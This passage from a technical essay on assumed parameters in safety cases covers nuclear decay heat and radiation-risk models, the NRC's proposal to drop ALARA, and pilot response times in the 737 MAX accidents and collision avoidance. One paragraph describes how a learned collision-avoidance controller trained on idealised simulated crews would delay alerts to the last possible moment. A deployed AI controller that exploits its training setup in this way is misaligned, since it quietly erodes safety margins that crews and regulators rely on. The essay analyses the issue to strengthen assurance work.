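Carmakers could use simple automatic braking as a guard that needs no machine learning, but it addresses only some of the 37 categories into which an American study sorted 5.9 million crashes. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against cars crossing at junctions. A guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but it would need machine learning, so the guard itself would have to be assured.

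Another option is to use two different learned systems and hope that they rarely fail together. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million. But some situations are hard for any system. If one in ten of each system's failures happens in a situation that defeats both, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times more often. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore do not accept diversity as strong assurance by itself, though they think it can make emergency interventions rarer. Nuclear plants similarly use a limitation system to correct many problems before the shutdown system has to act.

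Giving the network modest credit can greatly reduce how reliable the guard has to be. Suppose the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the guard misses one dangerous command in 100,000. The network can then give a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and by the 3/*n* rule, about 30,000 hours of testing without one would support that rate. Without credit for the network, the engineers might have to assume a dangerous command every hour, and the guard could miss only one in a billion. This calculation holds only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the network does, which is hard to show if both use the same camera.

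Collision avoidance is also difficult because a guard needs a safe action to fall back on, and a collision-avoidance system is already the last resort. Levelling off may be the wrong response when another aircraft is seconds away. To detect wrong advice from the network, the guard would need a better source of advice, and the obvious one is the table that the network replaced. This is a good reason to check the network against the table in advance, as the safety nets do.

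## Parameters taken from physics and radiation biology

Some physical values in an assurance case are very safe to rely on, but others are little better than an expert's guess. The drone in the earlier example sank below its minimum height because the air was falling faster than its monitor allowed for. No law of physics sets the monitor's bound on downdraught speed, so engineers would have to take it from weather records, and the next storm could exceed it.

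### From a half-life to a flood

A reactor's safety case contains physical numbers of at least four kinds:

| Kind of number | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of nature | Half-life of iodine-131, about 8 days | Somebody copies it wrongly or mixes up the units |
| Measured material property | How well uranium fuel conducts heat | The sample was new and the fuel in the reactor is old |
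| Fitted coefficient | The 0.023 in a common formula for heat flow into water | The accident lies outside the range of the experiments |
| Estimate of a rare natural event | Height of a once-in-10,000-years flood | The records cover only a century |

The half-life of radioactive iodine is the same in every reactor and does not change as the plant ages. Physicists know it to much better than 1%, so an assurance case needs little more than a reference to support it. But a case seldom depends only on such a number. To work out how much iodine people nearby would breathe in after an accident, an analyst also has to know how much escapes from the fuel, which depends on how hot the fuel gets.

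Material properties are less certain because they depend on the condition of the material. Uranium dioxide fuel, for example, conducts heat less well the longer it has been in a reactor. In 2009 the NRC warned operators that some older computer programs left out this effect. These programs used measurements that were correct for fresh fuel, so the temperatures they calculated for older fuel were too low.

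Since the 1930s, engineers have used a formula with the coefficient 0.023 to predict how quickly heat passes from a pipe wall into turbulent water. They chose 0.023 because it made the formula match experiments, and even within the range of those experiments the prediction can be off by 25%. A neural network trained to imitate a plant is an extreme case of fitting coefficients to data. It may have millions of them, and no formula suggests where they stop being valid.

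British nuclear plants have to withstand natural hazards so severe that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. A century of records has only about a 1% chance of including a flood that severe. Analysts therefore fit a curve to smaller floods and extend it, and the result can depend heavily on which curve they choose. The tsunami height used in the original design of Fukushima Daiichi was based on even less data, a single recorded wave.

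### Heat after shutdown

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. This decay heat starts at about 6% of full power and falls to a little over 1% within an hour or so. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the remaining decay heat could be 40 megawatts, enough to boil about 18 kilograms of water every second. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to replace it before the thin metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, get too hot.

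American rules set the limit for the cladding at 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C. The cladding is a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen, speeds up as the metal gets hotter, and leaves the tubes so brittle that they could shatter when cold water reaches them. In 1973, regulators lowered the limit from an interim 2,300 °F after considering laboratory tests on oxidised cladding. The same rule limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness. Researchers later found that cladding that has absorbed hydrogen during years in a reactor turns brittle with less oxidation than that, and in 2014 the NRC proposed limits that account for the hydrogen.

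The 2,200 °F limit is therefore a setting that regulators chose based on a measured material property. The decay heat is an assumed parameter. The older method of analysis requires analysts to take it from a 1971 draft standard and multiply it by 1.2. In the example, this raises the decay heat from 40 megawatts to 48, so the pumps have to replace about 21 kilograms of water a second instead of 18. The extra 20% roughly matched the uncertainty in the data for the first minutes after shutdown. By 1979, better measurements had cut that uncertainty to a few per cent, but the 1.2 multiplier stayed in the rule.

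Analysts using the older method also had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its permitted power when the pipe broke, to allow for measurement error. In 2000 the NRC agreed that operators with more accurate instruments could assume less, and many plants have since raised their output by up to about 1.7%. This was a reasonable use of the margin because the 2% covered a known source of error, and operators could show that the error had shrunk.

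A bounding value is the worst value only for a particular claim. Low pressure in the building around the reactor slows the water returning to the core, so analysts assume a low pressure when they calculate the cladding temperature. When they check whether the building could burst, they have to assume a high one. A log entry that describes a pressure as "conservative" is therefore incomplete unless it states which claim it applies to.

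Combining pessimistic values can also produce a calculation that describes an impossible accident, so engineers learn little from it about which pump matters most or what the operators would see. Since 1988 the NRC has accepted an alternative called best-estimate analysis. Engineers use the most realistic model they have, state the uncertainty in its inputs, and show that the temperature would very probably stay below the limit, which in practice means a 95% probability.

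### Why 59 runs are enough, and for what

To show this, engineers draw a value for each uncertain input at random from its stated range, run the model, note the peak temperature and repeat. Let *T* be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of staying below *T*, so the chance that *n* independent runs all do so is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 runs, the chance that at least one exceeds *T* is

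1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 1 − 0.0485 ≈ 0.95.

With 58 runs, the confidence is just under 95%. If the hottest of the 59 runs reaches 1,950 °F, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below that temperature, and so below the limit. This result is close to the 3/*n* rule, which gives 3/59, or about 5%.

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the general result in 1941. It is popular because the number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or how the temperatures are distributed. Engineers who want to bound the temperature, the oxidation and the hydrogen together need more runs, typically 124.

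The runs have to be random and independent, and the engineers have to accept the result of the first batch. If they run two batches of 59 and report only the cooler one, their confidence falls from 95% to about 90.5%.

The ranges for the inputs also have to be right. Suppose each extra 1% of decay heat raises the peak temperature by 15 °F, and the engineers draw the decay heat from a range centred 5% too low. Every run is then about 75 °F too cool, including the hottest. If two inputs tend to be bad at the same time but the engineers draw them independently, the 59 runs will contain too few of the worst combinations. Anything the model leaves out, such as the ageing of the fuel, is missing from every run.

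This makes a best-estimate analysis harder to review than the older method. The 1.2 was crude, but a reviewer could see it. In the newer method, the margin depends on dozens of ranges, each of which needs evidence.

Even if everything is right, up to 5% of the runs could exceed the bound, and the method does not limit by how much. Regulators can accept this because the accident is rare. If a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years, a 5% chance of exceeding the bound comes to once in two million years. This reasoning does not apply to a learned controller that chooses an action every second. To show that fewer than one in a million of its manoeuvres went wrong, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure.

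### From a dose to a cancer risk

Physicists could replace the 1.2 because they can measure decay heat. Nuclear safety also depends on a figure for the cancer risk from a very small dose of radiation, which nobody can measure in the same way.

The unit of dose is the sievert, which weights the energy that the body absorbs by the harm that each type of radiation does to each organ. American rules mostly use the rem, and 1 millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem. The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and artificial sources, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

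Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), every dose adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size:

extra risk = *b* × dose.

A common round figure for *b* is 5% per sievert for death from cancer. For 1 mSv the extra risk is

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

About 20% of Americans die of cancer, so a single millisievert would raise a person's risk from 20% to 20.005%. Pappas reports an NRC calculation in which 1 mSv every year raises it to 20.35%. The two figures agree if the person receives the dose for 70 years, because 70 × 0.005% is 0.35%.

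The value of *b* comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The NRC quotes the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, which finds that the survivors' cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray (100 mSv for gamma rays). The ICRP also accepts that population studies generally cannot show whether a few tens of millisieverts cause any cancer. It halves the slope for low doses because small or slow exposures seem to do less harm per unit of dose than large, sudden ones. The right factor is a matter of scientific judgement. Without this reduction, the risk from 1 mSv would be about one in 10,000.

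Some arithmetic shows why studies of low doses have such trouble. Suppose *N* people each receive 1 mSv, and researchers know that exactly 20% would otherwise die of cancer. The model predicts 0.00005*N* extra deaths. By chance alone, the number of cancer deaths typically varies by √(0.2 × 0.8 × *N*), or 0.4√*N*. For the extra deaths to be twice as large as that variation,

0.00005*N* = 0.8√*N*, which gives *N* = 256 million.

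The study needs about 2.6 million people at 10 mSv and about 26,000 at 100 mSv. In practice, researchers also do not know the 20% baseline rate exactly. If slightly heavier smoking raised the exposed group's rate to 20.01%, the difference would be twice the predicted effect of 1 mSv.

Large studies have still found evidence of increased cancer risk below 100 mSv. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers whose total dose was under 100 milligray. Pappas gives the range in such studies as under 100 millirem, or 1 mSv. This is probably a slip, since a study of that size could not detect the effect predicted at that dose. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis that put any threshold for cancer no higher than 10 mSv. The evidence counts against a high threshold but cannot show what happens at 1 mSv.

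### What depends on the slope

Regulators use the slope to turn a tolerable risk into a dose. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's principles, for example, set an objective of 0.02 mSv a year for people outside a nuclear site. At a slope of 5% per sievert, that dose carries a risk of one in a million for each year of exposure.

The slope can also determine how often an accident is allowed to happen. One of the NRC's safety goals is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer, an increase of roughly two in a million a year. Suppose an accident would give each neighbour 50 mSv. On the linear model, that dose adds a 0.25% chance of dying of cancer, so the goal allows such an accident about once in 1,250 years. If doses below 100 mSv were harmless, the accident would not count towards this goal, however often it happened.

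Even decisions about money depend on it. If a regulator values preventing one death at $10 million, then saving one person 10 mSv, or 1 rem, is worth

0.0005 × $10 million = $5,000.

The NRC publishes a value of this kind and finds that nuclear companies generally set their own benchmarks well above it. It attributes much of the gap to the rule it now wants to remove.

### The NRC's proposal to drop ALARA

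For about fifty years, American nuclear operators have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model, and to consider fixed limits instead.

The NRC published its answer in July 2026. It found no scientific agreement on a threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for regulators to use, so it kept the linear model as the best available. It also kept the basic dose limits of 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. But it proposed to replace ALARA in its regulations and guidance with a "graded approach", in which rising doses trigger set measures, such as shielding or more careful work planning.

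Workers could also exceed certain annual limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and companies could apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

According to Pappas, operators would not have to reduce a public dose from plant releases if it was already below a new threshold of 0.25 mSv a year. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 0.03 mSv. ASNT (2026), a society for industrial testing, reports that NRC staff member David Garmon described 0.25 mSv at a public meeting as a threshold for reporting releases, and said that operators would still have to monitor and record them down to zero. These descriptions could both be correct, because a rule can require operators to record releases without requiring them to reduce the dose.

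The NRC argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point, so inspectors can enforce it inconsistently and companies spend money on reductions too small to matter. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist who spoke to Pappas, agrees that people "just drove doses as low as possible" and forgot about what was reasonable. The industry says it would keep doses low even without ALARA, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

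The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, accuses the NRC of giving in to political pressure while confirming the science behind the linear model (*NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, 2026). Edwin Lyman of the group wants the NRC to improve ALARA instead. He told McDermott (*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026) that ALARA already allows trade-offs against cost. The NRC said much the same in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. Katy Huff, a former nuclear energy official, had expected the agency to keep ALARA and clarify what "reasonable" means.

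The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it is at least as good a reason for a clearer definition as for removal. The expected benefit of removal is also small. The NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, while Pappas notes that a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

The most serious objection concerns the workers' limit. At 50 mSv a year for 45 years, a worker would receive 2.25 sieverts, which at 5% per sievert adds about 11 percentage points to the risk of dying of cancer. The epidemiologist David Richardson gave Pappas a figure of about 20%, which seems to include cancers that people survive. The American regulator of workplace safety treats one extra death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. On the linear model, a worker would reach that level after 20 mSv, or less than five months at the limit.

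Workers' actual doses are far below the NRC's limit of 50 mSv a year. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 20 mSv a year, and the NRC earlier decided that matching this was not worth the cost because workers already received less. But they received those low doses while ALARA was in force, so removing ALARA would also remove part of the support for the NRC's decision to keep its limit at 50 mSv. Kathryn Higley, president of the American council on radiation protection, told McDermott that the country may need to align its limit with the international one if ALARA goes. If an assurance case linked the limit to ALARA, a change to ALARA would prompt somebody to review the limit.

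The rule was still a proposal when Brumfiel reported on it in late August 2026 (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*). The public could comment until 31 August. The NRC's rulemaking schedule lists 23 November 2026, apparently as the target for the final rule, but does not show whether the agency met that date.

### Using a number that nobody can confirm

In 1991 the NRC adopted the linear model "as a policy matter" because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. It acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, or whether the effect is proportional to dose.

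A convention like the linear model can be good enough for some claims. Engineers can measure or calculate doses to check the claim that no neighbour receives more than 1 mSv a year. That claim remains true even if the linear model is wrong, because the regulator used the model only to help choose the limit. The claim that the plant will cause less than one death from cancer depends directly on the model's slope, so a case that makes it must account for uncertainty about the model.

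The ICRP recommends the linear model for setting dose limits but advises against using it to calculate deaths from tiny doses to large populations. For example, the model predicts five deaths if ten million people each receive 0.01 mSv. In Catherine Elgin's terms, the model would be "true enough" for setting limits but not for estimating these deaths.

A disputed value is harder to accept when its error could fall on the unsafe side. The linear model probably overstates the risk if there is a threshold, but it could understate it if the ICRP's factor of 2 is wrong. Overstating one risk can also make another worse. Higley gives the example of a worker who wears full protective equipment and a respirator to avoid a little airborne radioactivity. Suppose the equipment spares the worker 0.1 mSv, which on the linear model avoids a risk of five in a million. If heat and slower work add more risk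 than that, the equipment does more harm than good. If the model overstates the danger of radiation, it takes even less heat stress for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

A company that trained a controller to balance radiation dose against cost would build the slope into the controller's reward. If the regulator later changed the convention, the company would have to retrain the controller, so it should log the slope as a choice that may change.

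### Physical laws as premises for AI safety

Some researchers hope to find firmer ground for AI safety in physics itself, since no software can break a physical law. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the amount of useful work that a system brings about for each unit of information it processes irreversibly. The theory builds on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

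*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Fagan derives several conditions for safety from this framework. A system should keep some capacity in reserve to correct errors and should recover from disturbances. There should also be limits on how much work it brings about per second and how much information it irreversibly processes:

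work per second ≤ *P*(max), irreversible information per second ≤ *I*(max).

Fagan gives no numerical values for these limits. Unlike Landauer's minimum, they do not follow from the laws of physics, so somebody would have to choose them. In an assurance case, they are settings, and a reviewer would need to know why the chosen values are safe.

Landauer's principle sets too loose a limit on computation to supply these parameters. A computer chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 1,000 watts uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, this would be about 350,000 times the minimum energy the principle requires, so the principle allows far more computation on the same power. A strict limit on electricity would not be enough either, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Any limit low enough to rule out human-level intelligence on physical grounds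 would also rule out most useful computers.

A limit on work has a different problem, which is that a monitor would have to predict the effects of each command to enforce it. Fagan counts everything that an action sets off in the outside world, such as a large automated action triggered by flipping a single bit. This is the right thing to count, since a command to withdraw a control rod takes almost no energy and can add a great deal of power to a reactor. But predicting such effects requires a model of the plant, with all its material properties and fitted coefficients.

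A system's intelligence in Fagan's sense is also hard to measure. In the numerical examples, useful work means memory capacity in one case and correct classifications in another, and Fagan accepts that such measures need not match across systems. Engineers could therefore learn little about one controller from a safe range for another.

Fagan argues that intelligent systems tend to preserve their own internal structure, because rebuilding it wastes information processing. The claim about waste is plausible for a system that has to rebuild what it lost and then do the same work. But the claim that systems are driven towards efficiency relies on a separate idea about how matter far from equilibrium evolves, which Fagan presents as a conjecture. A safety case that cited this result would depend on that conjecture, even if the rest of the physics were well established.

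Adam Shimi, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, described the general difficulty in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022). Engineers normally work within bounds, such as the greatest load on a bridge, but Shimi found only "the loosest bounds given by the laws of physics" on the power of future AI systems to change the world. Researchers could look for a solution that works without any bound, find a tighter bound that holds, or enforce one. Shimi warned against assuming a bound merely because it makes a proof possible.

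An assurance case for collision avoidance needs a limit on how fast other aircraft can fly. The speed of light is an indisputable limit, but ACAS Xu begins to track another aircraft at 10 nautical miles, which light covers in about 60 millionths of a second. A case with only that limit could not be used to guarantee the crew any warning. A useful case needs an assumed maximum of something like 600 knots. That figure comes from the design of aircraft and the rules they fly under, and it could be wrong for a military jet.

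Enforcing a bound is often the most practical of Shimi's options. A control rod's motor can withdraw the rod from a reactor only so fast, and analysts already assume that top speed when they calculate the effects of an accidental withdrawal. A learned controller cannot exceed that speed, whatever its weights are. But the limit depends on the particular motor and its power supply, so the log needs to record who measured it and include an instruction to recheck the case before anyone fits a faster motor.

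## Pilot and operator reaction times as assumed values

Certified aircraft and reactors have depended on assumed human response times for decades. Engineers can choose a control rod motor slow enough to be safe, but they can't choose how quickly a pilot recognises a failure, so they have to assume a value. These response times are the clearest example of safety cases already relying on numbers from psychology and neuroscience, and two fatal accidents have shown how such assumptions can be wrong.

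### A quarter of a second in the laboratory

A person waiting to press a single button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second to respond. Choosing between several buttons takes longer. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that the time rises by a roughly constant amount whenever the number of choices doubles. Even with eight buttons, a practised person usually responds in less than a second.

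These results are repeatable because the person already knows what the signal will be, where it will appear and what to do about it. A pilot whose aircraft develops a fault has to notice it, work out what it is, choose a procedure and then act. The final hand movement takes little of the total time.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, cites FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took much longer than FAA guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Competing alarms can slow people further by narrowing their attention to one alarm.

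A laboratory reaction time is a lower limit on a pilot's response. An engineer could use it to rule out an assumed value of 0.1 seconds, but not to choose between four seconds and twelve.

### Four seconds and one degree

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The assumption that failed was about pilots, and a learned controller's safety case could easily contain the same one, even though engineers wrote the rules for MCAS by hand.

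MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so one false reading could make it push the nose down when nothing was wrong. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS would start again five seconds later. They had to use two cutout switches to end the cycle, which is a step in the runaway stabiliser procedure.

The assumed response time came from guidance for test flights. The FAA tells test pilots to wait before correcting a deliberate malfunction, often allowing one second for recognition and three for reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this delay as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so before the pilot responded it would move

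0.27 × (1 + 3) = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should have been able to overcome easily.

The reviewers found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so the usual figure needed no evidence. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to correct it, unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight.

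Boeing rated unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning it could make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work. The four-second response was one factor in that rating, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The usual standard allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours but does not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic one. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail to recover, it could hardly have justified relying on one sensor.

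### A simulator without the alarms

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed the pilots' responses. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier.

The engineers did not simulate the fault that would cause the movement. A false angle reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator got none of these warnings. They faced a much simpler problem, so the tests were weak evidence of how a crew would respond to a failed sensor.

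Boeing's records also contained a reason to doubt the four-second assumption. In a simulator session in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement and called the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines.

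One slow response is much more likely if slow responses are common than if they are rare, though it isn't enough to establish how many pilots are slow. A group of ten would include at least one pilot that slow about 1% of the time if one pilot in a thousand took that long, and about 65% of the time if one in ten did. The slow response should have been enough reason to reopen the assumption's entry and test more pilots.

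In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" rating. But it did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures, and one hazard table still listed the earlier limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. That June, a Boeing engineer warned that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Colleagues largely dismissed such concerns, and Boeing treated repeated activation as no worse than a single activation.

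### What three crews did

On 28 October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew corrected the resulting nose-down movement several times before using the cutout switches, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. They landed safely, but the captain did not report using the switches.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots corrected it each time, but their last few corrections were not enough. They never used the cutout switches, and all 189 people aboard died.

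On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight had the same kind of failure. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 2.4 degrees in total. The captain first used the trim switches about three seconds after the movement stopped. This was about 12 seconds after it began, three times the assumed delay, and the captain only partly corrected it. The crew later appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and hard to hold level. They apparently restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

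Assuming a longer reaction time is a harder fix to defend in the case of the second Lion Air crew. They countered MCAS repeatedly, and a measurement of how quickly they pressed the trim switches could have looked reassuring, but they did not identify the failure as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had assumed that pilots would both counter the movement and recognise the procedure, which are separate tasks with separate response times.

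The two Lion Air crews also had no description of MCAS in their manual, because Boeing had the FAA's permission to leave it out. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA tried to make the assumption true by reminding pilots of their duty. It ordered airlines to add instructions on false angle readings and the runaway stabiliser procedure, but still did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system in a message to airlines three days later, and the second aircraft crashed four months after that. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the warnings from a failed sensor differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made the fault slower to diagnose.

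### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers re-examine every safety assessment in which they had assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots, for all American-certified airliners, not just the 737 MAX. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions and to require cockpit systems that help pilots decide which problem to deal with first.

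Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers validate recognition and reaction times for each failure, with all the warnings that would accompany it. Indonesian investigators found the four-second assumption unrealistic, ThePrint reported, and Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, according to CBS News.

Yet Boeing's review found no violation of FAA rules, and a draft FAA review agreed. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, told the House committee's staff that what the agency learned after the first accident raised no serious concerns, because the cockpit was designed to rely on pilots to intervene. Compliance gives little protection when the guidance itself contains the bad assumption, and other manufacturers could have followed the same guidance in good faith.

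### What the law now asks for

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, a manufacturer seeking a new or amended certificate for an airliner will have to account for realistic response times to abnormal conditions. It must support these times with test data, analysis or another technical method, and consider the scientific consensus among human-factors experts. But this duty starts only the day after the FAA issues certain regulations under the Act.

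Since 27 December 2022, a separate provision has required new airliner types to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their actions. The provision exempts applications made before the Act, but Congress later required safety improvements to the 737 MAX. The deadline for newly built aircraft is one year after certification of the 737-10, the largest model, and for those already flying it is three years after.

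The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA's *N 8110.120* is part of its interim policy on these disclosures. Disclosure matters because even a good rule on response times would be of little use if the regulator never saw an unfavourable test.

Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA now requires boards assessing the training for a new airliner to include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both American and foreign carriers. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists a method for predicting crew errors, published in December 2024, and one for choosing representative test pilots, published a year later.

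None of this gives engineers a table of correct response times, and such a table may not be possible. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), written for the FAA, draws on a research review and interviews with ten of the agency's staff. They found that the more closely a response time in seconds describes a particular situation, the less it applies to others. They recommend a repository of past FAA decisions and suggest exploring whether the agency could collect data on pilots' performance after an aircraft enters service. These steps seem more useful than replacing four seconds with another universal figure. The FAA's 2024 circular on system safety still lets analysts assume that the crew will respond successfully if specialists judge the task reasonable.

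### Slow pilots and pilots who go the wrong way

Collision avoidance is an easier task, because the advisory tells the crew what to do. In the standard pilot model, the pilot starts a 0.25 g manoeuvre five seconds after the first advisory. If the advisory later strengthens or reverses, the pilot responds within 2.5 seconds at 0.35 g. Radar recordings from near Boston showed that only 13% of responses matched the software's assumption about the first manoeuvre.

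In the earlier example, a crew gains about 460 feet after a five-second delay and about 340 feet after a ten-second delay. The claim of 400 feet fails if the delay exceeds about 7.4 seconds. Whether the margin of about 2.4 seconds beyond the five-second delay is enough depends on how much crews' reaction times vary, which an average does not show.

Suppose that half of all crews respond within five seconds, and that delays follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, with a long tail of slow ones. The share of crews who miss the 400 feet then depends heavily on that tail:

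| One crew in 20 takes longer than | Crews who gain less than 400 feet |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 17% |
| 15 seconds | 28% |

All three rows have the same median, so a log entry that gives only "five seconds" could describe any of them.

A longer delay also can't represent a crew who manoeuvre in the wrong direction, as 24% did near Boston. Suppose two aircraft both have TCAS, and one is advised to climb and the other to descend. If both crews respond after five seconds, the aircraft end up about 920 feet apart. If one crew do nothing, the aircraft are still about 460 feet apart. But if the crew advised to climb descend instead, also after five seconds, the aircraft stay level with each other and collide. A design can therefore tolerate one very slow crew and still fail when a crew promptly manoeuvre the wrong way, as happened at Überlingen.

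Proofs have the same limits. A pilot who pulls up more gently than Julian and Kochenderfer assumed, for example, is outside their proof.

Training a learned controller could use up whatever margin the pilot model leaves. If a network were trained with simulated crews who always take exactly five seconds to respond, and were penalized for unnecessary alerts, training would favor waiting longer to avoid more of those alerts. It could push each alert back to about 22.6 seconds before the crossing, the last moment at which those crews could still gain 400 feet. Any slower crew would then fall short of 400 feet. If the simulated crews' reaction times varied as real crews' do, and the penalty for a collision were high enough, training would favor alerts early enough for the slow crews.

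Designers can also take the pilot's delay out of the argument. Since 2009, some Airbus airliners have been able to fly a TCAS advisory on autopilot. The safety case then depends on the autopilot's response time, which engineers can measure, though the case still has to cover pilots who disconnect the autopilot.

### Thirty minutes without help

Nuclear engineers can more easily avoid relying on a quick human response. By a long-standing British convention, automatic systems should keep a reactor safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without help from the operators. American practice is less uniform. An industry standard sets minimum times based on the type of event and number of actions, and regulators can accept a shorter time if the company demonstrates it.

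The British convention affects the size of the equipment. If emergency pumps draw 800 kilograms of water a second from the 1,500-cubic-metre tank in the earlier example, the water lasts about 31 minutes, which gives an operator the half hour the convention requires to switch the pumps to another source. If the pumps drew twice as much, the plant would need a bigger tank or an automatic switch.

Thirty minutes is deliberately much longer than most operators need, so it works as a bounding value for slow responses. But operators may also do something harmful in that time, and assuming that they do nothing leaves this out. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a misleading instrument reading suggested that the reactor system contained too much water, so operators cut back the emergency cooling within about five minutes, and the core partly melted.

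### Putting a probability on operators

Analysts who want to give operators some credit use human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance that people will fail at a task. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. For diagnosing a single abnormal event, its basic estimates depend on the time available:

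| Time available for diagnosis | Median chance that the crew fail to diagnose it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

The handbook puts the 30-minute figure between 0.0001 and 0.01. This range comes mainly from expert judgement, because data on real emergencies were scarce. The curve is so steep that overestimating the available time by ten minutes can make the crew look ten times more reliable.

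THERP also corrects for people who make the same mistake together. Suppose that each of two operators would miss a problem 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it once in 10,000 times. For moderate dependence, THERP instead puts the chance that the second fails after the first at

(1 + 6*N*) / 7,

where *N* is the second operator's usual chance of failure. With *N* = 0.01, the result is about 15%, so both fail about 15 times in 10,000. This correction matters whenever a safety case counts a second pilot or operator as a backup, because both see the same confusing alarms.

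The NRC's newer method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), separates running out of time from getting the task wrong. Let *P*ₜ be the chance that the crew need more time than they have, and *P*꜀ the chance that they fail for some other reason, such as misunderstanding the situation. The total chance of failure is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*꜀)(1 − *P*ₜ).

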